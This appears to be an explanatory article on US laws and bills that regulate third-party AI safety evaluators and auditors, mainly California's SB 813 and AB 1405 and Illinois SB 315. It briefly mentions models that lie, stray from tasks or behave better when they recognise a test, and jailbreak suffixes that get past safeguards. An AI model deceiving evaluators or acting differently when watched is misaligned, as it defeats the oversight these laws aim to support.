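# Regulating third-party AI safety evaluators and auditors rather than developers

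## What third-party AI evaluation is and where a law can place its duties

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing, auditing or monitoring of an AI company's models or safety practices by people outside the company, called evaluators. An auditor is an evaluator who checks a company or a system against stated criteria and signs a conclusion. A developer is the company that trains a model. A frontier developer trains the most capable models, though each law defines this category differently.

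AI safety laws usually place their duties on developers, but on 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws about evaluators. SB 813 has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator or auditor. SB 813's enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), states that the new chapter does not require a company to engage an IVO before it builds or runs an AI system in the state.

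### What evaluators do and who they are

Much of an evaluator's work is measuring what a model can do. Researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. A high score in hacking or biology is also a warning, since the same skill could help someone break into a network or make a weapon. The developer may respond with safeguards, such as making the model decline certain requests from the general public. Evaluators also look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying or straying from the assigned task.

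Evaluators separately test whether the safeguards hold by attacking them, which is called red teaming. Some attacks rely on clever wording, and others are automated. For example, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) mentions models that generate strings of seemingly random characters which, when appended to a user's request, get it past the defences of systems such as ChatGPT.

An audit of safety practices covers the company more than the model. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer did what a law or its own safety plan requires. A developer with a weak plan can pass this kind of audit. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the plan would keep the risk acceptably low if the developer followed it fully.

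Tests and audits assess a model or a company at one moment. Continuous monitoring covers the time between them and requires an evaluator inside the company. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced an arrangement of this kind with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have almost as much access as an employee. NPR calls it the first embedded partnership in the field.

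These distinctions matter when a legislature defines whom a law covers. California's register, for example, covers audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover a laboratory that only measures whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

The evaluators themselves are a mixed group:

- **Non-profits.** METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grew out of the evaluations team at another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and works with models that developers have not yet released. Apollo Research is a second alignment research group whose services developers retain, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.
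- **Commercial testers.** Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to find out whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons.
- **Accounting firms.** Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants satisfy several of its rules by following the standards of their own profession.
- **Government institutes.** The United Kingdom created its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 to provide evaluations that answer to the public.

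### Two questions to ask of any law

A legislature that wants outside evaluation must decide both whether to require developers to undergo an audit and whether to regulate who may act as auditor. American laws and bills include examples of all four combinations.

| | Developer need not undergo an audit | Developer must undergo an audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Law regulates who may audit** | *Auditor only:* California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | *Both:* the federal FRONTIER Act (a 2026 bill) |
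| **Law does not regulate who may audit** | *Neither:* California's SB 53 as enacted (2025) | *Developer only:* Illinois SB 315 (2026) |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and publish a safety plan but lets them decide whether to get outside audits. New York's RAISE Act falls in the same category. Illinois modelled its law on those two but added a requirement for an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would also require large developers to undergo yearly compliance audits and the very largest to retain a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER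 Act* (2026) lists no action after its referral to committee that day.

The table leaves out some differences. "Regulates who may audit" covers both mandatory registration and optional designation. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered audit in California without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Under SB 813, an evaluator without the state's designation can keep working but cannot call itself a designated IVO. Illinois requires the auditor to be independent. This limits whom the developer may choose, but the duty still falls on the developer.

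### Where the idea of licensed private regulators came from

The main theory behind these schemes predates ChatGPT. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, set it out in a 2020 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Their expanded article starts from two problems. The first is that legislatures lack the technical skill to turn broad aims into workable requirements for a fast-changing technology. The second is that they have therefore tended to leave the details to industry and private standards bodies, which are not accountable to voters. This matters little for some products because people agree on the goal, such as preventing boiler explosions on riverboats. But Hadfield and Clark argue that AI standards settle contested questions, such as what counts as discrimination, which engineers have no mandate to decide.

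Their remedy is a market in regulation. They explain how it would work using the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon.

1. The government sets the outcome. It might demand high confidence that a model will withstand the best current attempts to extract help with a listed class of toxins, and appoint an expert group to judge what "high confidence" means.
2. Private red-teaming companies apply for licences and show the expert group that their methods achieve that outcome.
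3. From an announced date, every frontier developer must hold a paid contract with a licensed company. It can choose among them and it can switch, so the licensees compete.
4. The government goes on testing the licensees' results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any company that falls short.

In the third step, licensees compete only on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark do not want developers shopping for lenient treatment, so the licence has to keep quality at the level the government chose. That depends on the fourth step, in which officials check licensees' results. A licensee is paid by the companies it regulates, so without those checks, the easiest way to win customers is to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark concede this and cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX as cases where governments did not provide this oversight.

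They also concede that a competitive market of regulators would be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies build a given kind of system. This applies strongly to frontier AI, which has few developers. Six companies signed the safety pledges that President Trump unveiled on 29 September 2026, and one of those, NVIDIA, is mainly a chipmaker. The theory also promises to save officials effort, because they would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand firms, but that saving mostly disappears when there are no more developers than regulators. Expertise is a better argument for private verifiers at the frontier, since governments struggle to recruit the engineers who could do this work. Private verifiers would only partly solve that problem, because a government needs its own engineers to judge them.

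Congress considered a much milder bill, the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI (VET AI) Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on how developers test their own systems and work with outside evaluators. A 15-member advisory committee would recommend criteria for accrediting auditors, according to FedScoop's *Senate legislation to establish third-party AI audit guidelines is now bipartisan*, and NIST would study existing evaluators' capabilities. These steps would lay the groundwork for an auditing profession, but the bill would not require auditors to be licensed or developers to hire them. MeriTalk reported that the bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee, but it went no further before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it on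 31 July 2025, and LegiScan's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) records only a referral to committee.

Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, brought the regulatory-markets idea into state politics. *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, by its co-founder Andrew Freedman, reports that 65% of the voters Fathom polled would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails, compared with 50% for the companies alone and 45% for the federal government. Fathom then took the idea to hundreds of people in government, business and academia, and settled on a body it called the multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO). A state would license MROs to write best practices and to audit and certify AI companies against them.

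Some of the supporting evidence is weak. A coalition of companies and scholars differs from a private certifier that developers hire, so the poll is not evidence that voters would trust an MRO. Freedman also cites historical precedents, particularly the railroads, which created North America's time zones in 1883, and the engineers who wrote the internet's protocols. In both cases, nearly everyone gained from one common rule. Hadfield and Clark put screw threads and steel rails in that category but argue that AI standards do not belong there.

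Fathom also made a larger change to Hadfield and Clark's theory, which would compel developers to buy regulatory services. Fathom proposed letting developers opt in and offering protection in negligence lawsuits to those who did. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney put the plan into SB 813, replacing unrelated text about occupational therapists' records. Under the amended bill, the state attorney general would designate MROs for three years at a time, after judging whether each applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk".

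The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813* (2025), shows that the bill fell far short of a system in which government sets outcomes and polices the bodies that verify them. The bill set no threshold for how independent a multistakeholder regulatory organisation (MRO) had to be from the AI industry. Each MRO would audit its own independence and report the findings. The attorney general could revoke an MRO's designation, for instance after a model it had certified caused significant harm, but could not alter its plan. According to the analysis, Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

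That version stalled in 2025. The version of SB 813 that became law a year later kept the state credential but dropped the promise of legal protection, so a court may treat an audit only as relevant evidence. Over about six years, the idea moved from the "both" cell of the table to the "auditor only" cell, first becoming voluntary and then losing most of the reward for taking part. Fathom does not seem committed to the voluntary form. It welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which would make participation mandatory again, and praised the Act's competing verifiers and revocable licences.

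### Whether to start with the auditor

The best reason to regulate auditors first is that requiring audits achieves nothing if nobody is qualified to do them. AI evaluation is still immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it "remains notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the tester wants, and there is little agreement on what the key risks are. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that test results are often a poor guide to a model outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result.

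If a legislature required audits now, developers would have to hire auditors but would have little reason to prefer a demanding one to a lenient one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations that undergo an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. On this view, a state should establish what makes an auditor competent and independent before it requires audits.

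However, a qualified auditor can do little if developers don't have to let it in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio's recent work for OpenAI supports his point. The two agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test the Astra model before its release, but SecureBio got only four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more are often necessary. SecureBio was competent to do the work but had no right to more time, and a state credential would not have given it one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same worry from evaluators: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back ..."

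The debate over whom to regulate reflects a disagreement about whether the supply of competent auditors or the demand for them comes first. Those who would start with auditors assume that competent ones must exist before the law can require developers to use them. Hadfield and Clark expect a compulsory market to create much of the competence, because guaranteed customers would draw donations and investment to groups that are now small. A law that regulates only auditors has to rely on voluntary demand, and some exists. The September pledges include work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and Anthropic brought in Accenture although no law required it. But a developer that volunteers for evaluation also chooses the evaluator and sets the terms.

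A shortage of qualified auditors justifies delay only while it lasts, whereas the lack of a right of entry will persist unless the law changes. The argument for regulating auditors first is therefore a weak argument for regulating only them. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government announce two dates together, one for licensing evaluators and one from which developers must hire them. Illinois set only the date for developers. Its law, signed in July 2026, delays the first audits until 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California has set dates for auditors but none for developers, although Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise, in November 2026, on whether evaluators should be embedded in the companies that build the most powerful systems.

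## How California's 2026 laws regulate the auditor

The Government Operations Agency will run both AB 1405's mandatory register of auditors and SB 813's voluntary IVO credential. As of early December 2026, neither is operating, so California has no registered AI auditors or designated IVOs.

### Registration under AB 1405

The duty to register, which starts on 1 January 2029, applies to covered AI audits: audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. Under the enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, an auditor that registers must file:

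- its business name and contact details
- a list of the California laws or regulations under which it conducts covered audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

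The auditor may redact trade secrets from the operating procedure. It must pay an annual fee, which the agency will set at no more than the reasonable cost of running the scheme. It must also display its agency-issued registration number on every advertisement for covered audits. The agency publishes the filing online, next to a notice that registration is not a state endorsement. The auditor must update its entry within 90 days of any material change.

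None of this tests whether an auditor is competent. An applicant without accreditations can leave that entry blank, and AB 1405 gives the agency no express power to reject a complete filing because the applicant looks unskilled. The law addresses competence only later, by requiring the auditor to staff each audit with people who together have the knowledge and skills to do it properly. If an auditor doesn't do this, the agency will probably find out only when someone complains. The statute alone creates a public directory of auditors who must follow rules of conduct, though the agency could make the scheme more demanding by adopting regulations and further professional standards.

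The most detailed of those rules concern the audit report, which the auditor must give to the audited company. The report must include the audit's scope and objectives, its results and the evidence for them. Where appropriate, it must also describe measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. It must cover whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, where those standards fall within the audit's scope.

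The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. For example, an auditor whom a company kept away from its incident logs would have to say so. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed AB 1405's requirements. This statement covers how the auditor worked, not whether the AI system is safe. Only the audited company has a right to the report, since AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

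A registered auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. It must stay independent of the company it audits and may not audit its own earlier work. It must also follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Because the field has so few settled methods, that qualification could excuse auditors from much of this last requirement.

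AB 1405 treats a licensed accountant or accounting firm as independent, and its report as sufficient, if the report covers the required subject matter and the auditor follows the California Accountancy Act and the conduct code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm that conducts covered audits must still register and file the same information as any other auditor. The official digest printed with the bill describes the provision for accountants as an exemption from some requirements for "reporting information to the agency", but the operative text contains no such exemption.

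### Complaints and removal

Enforcement starts with a complaint. The agency must set up an online form where any individual can report misconduct by a registered auditor. It keeps each report for as long as the auditor stays registered and for ten years afterwards, and shares reports with other state agencies that need them for enforcement. AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections, so the agency will depend heavily on people who have seen an audit from the inside, most likely the auditor's own employees. An auditor may not stop employees from using the form or going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is breaking AB 1405's rules.

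The agency may investigate a complaint but does not have to. It can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and can refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement body. Before removing an auditor, it must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own, so its main sanction is removal, which from 2029 will prevent an auditor from doing covered audits.

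If the agency determines that an accountant or accounting firm in good standing has violated AB 1405, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. This is arguably a stronger threat than removal from the registry, because the Board licenses accountants for all their public practice, and AI audits will be a small part of that. However, the Board has no particular knowledge of AI, and it will decide whether an AI audit was good enough.

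AB 1405 is weakest against auditors who never register. Its provisions on investigation and removal apply to registered auditors, and it sets no penalty for selling a covered audit without registering. The Attorney General might still sue under California's general unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other statutes. But it is odd for a registration law to include no penalty for violating its central prohibition, and a follow-up bill could easily add one.

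### Designation under SB 813

Under SB 813, evaluators can choose to apply to the agency for IVO status. An applicant must submit its qualifications, information that addresses the agency's published criteria, and any documents the agency needs to verify the application. It must also describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. The agency then decides whether the applicant and its chosen methods are good enough.

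The agency has to write the criteria first. The chaptered text of SB 813 requires it to consider existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors, AI companies and independent experts. At a minimum, it must consider whether the applicant:

- assesses the risks of an AI system or model and identifies the metrics and methods behind that assessment
- has staff or contractors with sufficient technical expertise
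- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, which includes refusing any payment that depends on its findings
- is independent of the company it assesses, both in its management and in the conclusions it reaches

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take six factors into account: failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. The agency weighs these factors, so none of them ends a designation automatically. The version of the bill that an Assembly committee considered in July 2026 lacked the cybersecurity factor and applied the other five to registered auditors. Adding it makes sense, because someone trying to steal an unreleased model might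 find an evaluator's systems easier to break into than the developer's.

SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors", but it does not set the groups' size or balance. The groups advise on the criteria and procedures, and the agency reports their findings to the Legislature. Engineers who work for developers will therefore help shape the criteria for who is fit to evaluate those companies. Including engineers from rival companies should stop any one company from tailoring the criteria to an evaluator it likes. It won't help where the rivals want the same thing, and they may all prefer evaluators who are easy to work with.

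A designated IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to its application information, as well as any changes in its governance or funding that are relevant to its independence. The IVO may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify any redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

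That report covers only the IVO itself and does not have to describe what the IVO found when it examined a model. According to the successive digests that CalMatters reproduces, earlier versions of the bill would have required each IVO to report on whether existing safety measures were adequate to deal with observed and potential risks. Under the enacted law, the Legislature will receive a yearly account of how the IVOs are organised rather than their assessment of AI risk.

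SB 813 also omits several details one might expect in a credentialing law: how long a designation lasts, whether applicants pay a fee, and what an IVO's assessment of a model must contain. The agency could settle some of this in its criteria. It cannot use SB 813 to create demand for IVOs, because hiring one is voluntary and an audit gives a company at most some help in a lawsuit.

### The standards commission that did not become law

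SB 813 does not create a commission, although some accounts say it does. Legislators removed the commission from the bill on 24 August 2026, about two weeks before the governor signed it. The bill-tracking service GovBuddy, in a summary it marked as verified on 15 September 2026, says the law establishes a "California AI Standards and Safety Commission" that designates IVOs and charges fees. The chaptered text further down the same page contains no commission, and the summary matches a version of the bill that legislators had already rewritten by mid-June.

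CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* wrongly describes SB 813 as a framework for audits of compliance with state law, which fall mainly under AB 1405. Its headline also wrongly implies that audits are now mandatory.

Removing the commission changed what SB 813 can do. Under the earlier plan, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 1 July 2026, a seven-member commission would have published two tiers of standards. The minimum compliance standards would have specified what a system needed to meet California law. The advanced safety standards would have described systems that substantially exceeded that minimum, and IVOs would have specialised in applying them. An IVO also had to be able to verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk.

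The enacted criteria are more modest. An independent verification organization (IVO) must be able to assess a system's risks and identify the metrics behind its assessment. No state body will publish a standard for acceptable risk, and an IVO does not have to decide whether a system's risk is acceptable. Two IVOs could therefore agree on every measurement of a model, disagree about whether the developer should release it, and both comply with SB 813. The law keeps the state-approved private firms in Hadfield and Clark's theory but omits the government-set outcome.

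SB 813 still contains wording left over from the commission. Its clause on lawsuits refers to audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter", although SB 813 no longer directs anyone to publish standards for AI systems. The working groups are to give input on "the identification of standards", so the agency may endorse existing ones. Until it does, it is unclear which audits the clause covers.

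### Which work the definitions cover

Whether an evaluator must register depends on what it examines. An internal control is a procedure a company uses to make sure it meets its obligations. SB 53, for instance, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and California's advisers now want to cut that to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). To meet the deadline, a developer needs a procedure for spotting incidents and telling whoever files the reports. An outside body that audits this internal control is conducting a covered AI audit, but one that only checks whether the model can write malware probably is not.

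Testing of safeguards is harder to classify. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its published safety plan, or frontier AI framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens. The filter is a system the developer has put in place for a model, and operating without it would violate the plan and therefore state law. A red team hired to attack the filter is then arguably auditing a covered control. The red team could reply that its work is a test, not an audit, because it issues no opinion against stated criteria. Neither law defines "audit", so the agency would help evaluators by settling the question in regulations.

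The ban's wording is also oddly broad. It applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, and the definition of a covered audit does not require the auditor to be an outsider. Read literally, it would stop a developer's own compliance staff from auditing the developer's controls. They could not solve this by registering, because the registry is for those who assess AI on behalf of a third party. Legislators can hardly have intended this, and a court would probably avoid reading the law that way. The ban also has no territorial limit, so an auditor in London who checks a developer's compliance with California law would seem to need a California registration.

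SB 813 has a more serious problem with its definitions, because the two laws use "AI auditor" differently. In AB 1405, an AI auditor is anyone who assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party. In SB 813, it is someone who conducts a "covered audit", which presumably means the covered AI audit that the statute defines in the next line. SB 813 then defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated. Read literally, this means only organisations that audit compliance controls can become IVOs, even though the point of the credential is expertise in risk. However, another clause says that SB 813 does not require an IVO to conduct compliance audits "in order to register with the agency".

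Most of the confusion comes from how the bill was amended. In the July version, a covered audit included an assessment against an advanced safety standard, so an IVO that did only those assessments was clearly an AI auditor. When legislators dropped the standards, they narrowed the definition of an audit to compliance controls but left the definitions that depend on it unchanged. The word "register" also looks like a leftover, since later edits changed "registered IVO" to "designated IVO" elsewhere in the bill.

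The more sensible reading is that a body that only tests models can become an IVO. Otherwise, the clause on compliance audits would have little purpose. This reading also fits the state's own description of the scheme in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), where IVOs assess systems for safety and risk, while registered auditors assess compliance with state law. Still, an unsuccessful applicant or a hostile litigant could use the literal definition to challenge the designation of a body that only tests models.

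The relationship between the two schemes is also unclear. The law-firm summary *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, published on Mondaq, treats IVO status as a second tier on top of registration, but neither chaptered text sets up that structure. SB 813 doesn't list registration under AB 1405 as a condition of designation, and legislators deleted an earlier provision that would have made SB 813 take effect only if AB 1405 passed. Unless the agency adds registration to its criteria, an IVO will need to register only if it also conducts covered audits.

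### An accounting firm and a capability tester

Suppose a large frontier developer hires a Californian accounting firm in 2029 to check that the developer has followed its published framework and has working procedures for reporting incidents. This is a covered AI audit, so the firm must register before it even advertises the service. It files its name, its 500-word description, its accreditations and its operating procedure, lists SB 53 among the laws under which it audits, and pays the fee. Its report may follow the accountants' attestation standards as long as the report covers the subjects that AB 1405 requires. The firm keeps its papers for ten years. It needs to apply for IVO status only if it wants to advertise expertise in AI risk, and it would then have to show the agency that it has people who can assess a model.

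The same firm does not have to file anything to advise the developer on how to design its controls, although it could not then audit those controls. It may also test models without filing, if it can find staff with the skills, and it may conduct the SB 53 audit itself without filing before 1 January 2029.

Audits under other states' laws are a harder case for the firm. The Illinois law, whose audits start in 2028, resembles SB 53 so closely that one set of controls may satisfy both. AB 1405 defines a covered audit by the controls the auditor examines, regardless of why the client commissioned it, so an audit that a developer buys to comply with Illinois law could also count as a covered audit in California. The firm could reasonably argue that such an audit is exempt, because AB 1405 does not affect audits required by another statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's own dates. But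 the agency or the courts would have to decide whether "another statute" includes one from Illinois, so the cautious course is to register.

Suppose the developer hires a non-profit like METR to test whether an unreleased model could plan and carry out a cyberattack. Because the non-profit is measuring what the model can do, it probably won't have to file anything in 2029 or later. It can run the tests, charge for them and publish whatever its contract allows.

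An evaluator that tests AI capabilities could still register, because AB 1405 opens the registry to anyone who assesses AI for somebody else. Registering would achieve little, because the evaluator would have no relevant California laws to list and the rules on reports, which govern covered audits, would not apply to its capability tests. A journalist or customer who saw its registration number might well assume that those rules did apply.

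SB 813 suits this non-profit better. To be designated, the non-profit would submit its staff's qualifications, its benchmarks and methods, and evidence that it is independent of the developers it tests. It would then report on itself every year, and the agency could suspend it for reasons such as a security breach. But designation would not give it more access to the next model.

The developer might then ask the non-profit to confirm that the company ran every test its framework promises before a release. SB 53 requires the developer to keep those promises, so from 2029 this work would be a covered audit, and the non-profit would have to register before doing it. Since the non-profit cannot rely on the special rules for accountants, its report would have to contain every item that AB 1405 lists. Evaluators who do both kinds of work, often in a single contract, will need to decide which parts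 count as a covered audit.

### The timetable and the first steps

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Newsom told the agency to implement them faster. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brings forward most of the dates in the statutes.

| Step | Date in the statute | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| IVO application requirements, designation criteria and suspension procedures | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
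| Auditor registry, fees and misconduct form | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Agency starts issuing registration numbers and publishing filings | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered covered AI audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Law-firm summaries give different deadlines for the agency to open the registry, and the one on Mondaq is inconsistent. Its main text gives 1 May 2027, while its closing list of deadlines gives 1 December 2027. The order confirms the December date, and the May date is the deadline for the IVO criteria.

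The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Newsom as saying that the order moved up the oversight of AI auditors "by a full year". That is about right for the registry, which comes 13 months early, but the IVO criteria come only eight months early. The order does not mention the section of AB 1405 that contains the ban. A governor can tell an agency to work faster, but bringing forward a prohibition on private parties would normally take a new statute.

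As a result, the registry should be open for 13 months before anyone has to join it. AB 1405's rules on reports, independence and record-keeping apply to any registered auditor and have no separate start date. An auditor that registers in December 2027 will take on duties that an unregistered competitor can avoid until 2029. Some will still register early to be listed, particularly if developers start to look for the listing. Those with the most to hide will presumably wait. During those 13 months, the agency's power to remove an auditor will be a weak threat, since a removed auditor could keep selling the same audits.

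The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend further changes to California's AI safety laws. On 23 September, Newsom's office named four outside experts to help, including Gillian Hadfield, co-author of *Regulatory Markets* (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The agency met the deadline and recommended mandatory oversight by licensed IVOs in its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The recommendations need legislation to take effect (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*), and legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

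The agency has made less of its work on existing laws public. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published draft IVO criteria, set a registration fee or convened a working group. The working groups are the most urgent because the agency must hear from them before it finishes the criteria, which are due in less than five months.

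## Laws and bills that also bind the developer

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Several other proposals would go further, but none was law in early December: the federal FRONTIER Act and the discussion draft it grew out of; a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress; California's recommendations of November 2026; and a House bill that would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. The proposals differ most in what the reviewer has to judge.

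### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer kept the promises in its frontier AI framework, while an adequacy assessment judges whether keeping them would be enough.

A developer's framework might promise to test each new model once for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and to have a senior executive consider the result before release. If the test shows that a model is very helpful, the executive can read the result, sign a form and release the model anyway. A compliance auditor who finds the test record and the signed form would pass the developer. An adequacy assessor would fail the framework, because nothing in it stops the release of a model that the test shows to be dangerous.

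A more careful developer might promise weekly tests by outside laboratories, skip two during a rushed launch and fail its compliance audit, even though its models are much safer than the first developer's. A law that requires only compliance audits therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, or to promise vaguely. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) cites framework language such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer can hardly break.

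California's SB 53 requires neither compliance audits nor adequacy assessments. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting developers, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Compliance audits fit that approach well, but adequacy assessments depart from it because an outsider can conclude that the developer designed its practices badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted both checks in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It also pointed out that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk that it has found in its own model.

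The practical argument for auditing only compliance is that auditors can already compare a developer's records with its promises, whereas experts disagree about how to measure a model's safety and how much safety is enough.

| Text | Who faces review | Reviewer and frequency | Reviewed against | After a bad result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | The developer's own framework (compliance) | State enforcement | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
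| Great American AI Act draft | Large frontier developers | Licensed IVO, twice a year | The Act's requirements and acceptable risk (both) | Report to the federal licensing official | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act succeeded it |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Three-year revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Independent auditor, yearly | The developer's own framework (compliance) | Fines of up to $1 million a day | House bill, no recorded action since July |
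| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Three-year revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Licensed IVO, ongoing, with a report at least every six months | Acceptable risk (adequacy), on top of the yearly compliance audit | Response to recommended fixes; emergency order if the danger is imminent | Same bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | Registered evaluator, periodically | No standard reported | A judge may halt the model if the danger is imminent | Private draft |
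| California's recommendations | Major developers of advanced models | Licensed IVO, ongoing | State baseline standards | State shutdown order in an emergency | Needs legislation |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered foundation models | NSA, before release | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | Release generally waits for the NSA's fixes | House bill, referred to committee in November |

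### Illinois SB 315

SB 315 applies to frontier model developers whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. From 1 January 2028, they must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

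A developer's framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, its cybersecurity, its internal governance, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its own models internally. But the developer decides how much to promise on each, so the one-test framework could probably comply.

The Act requires developers to implement their frameworks as well as publish them, so an audit that finds a developer has not followed its framework would be evidence of a violation. Two state offices enforce the Act, the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Private individuals cannot sue under it. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or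 serious injury. Both offices will therefore hear about serious incidents much sooner than an annual audit could reveal them.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties both start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first auditors may therefore have only a few months of conduct under an Illinois framework to examine, although developers that already follow a framework under SB 53 will have longer records. Auditors must also work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AI safety has few of these. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what a proper audit involves. The agency has a year to do this, and it would cost little.

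A single state's audit could still be useful nationally. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois already amount to a national standard, because frontier developers operate everywhere. A developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for Illinois, so an audit there should also show other states whether the developer keeps its promises to them.

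### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

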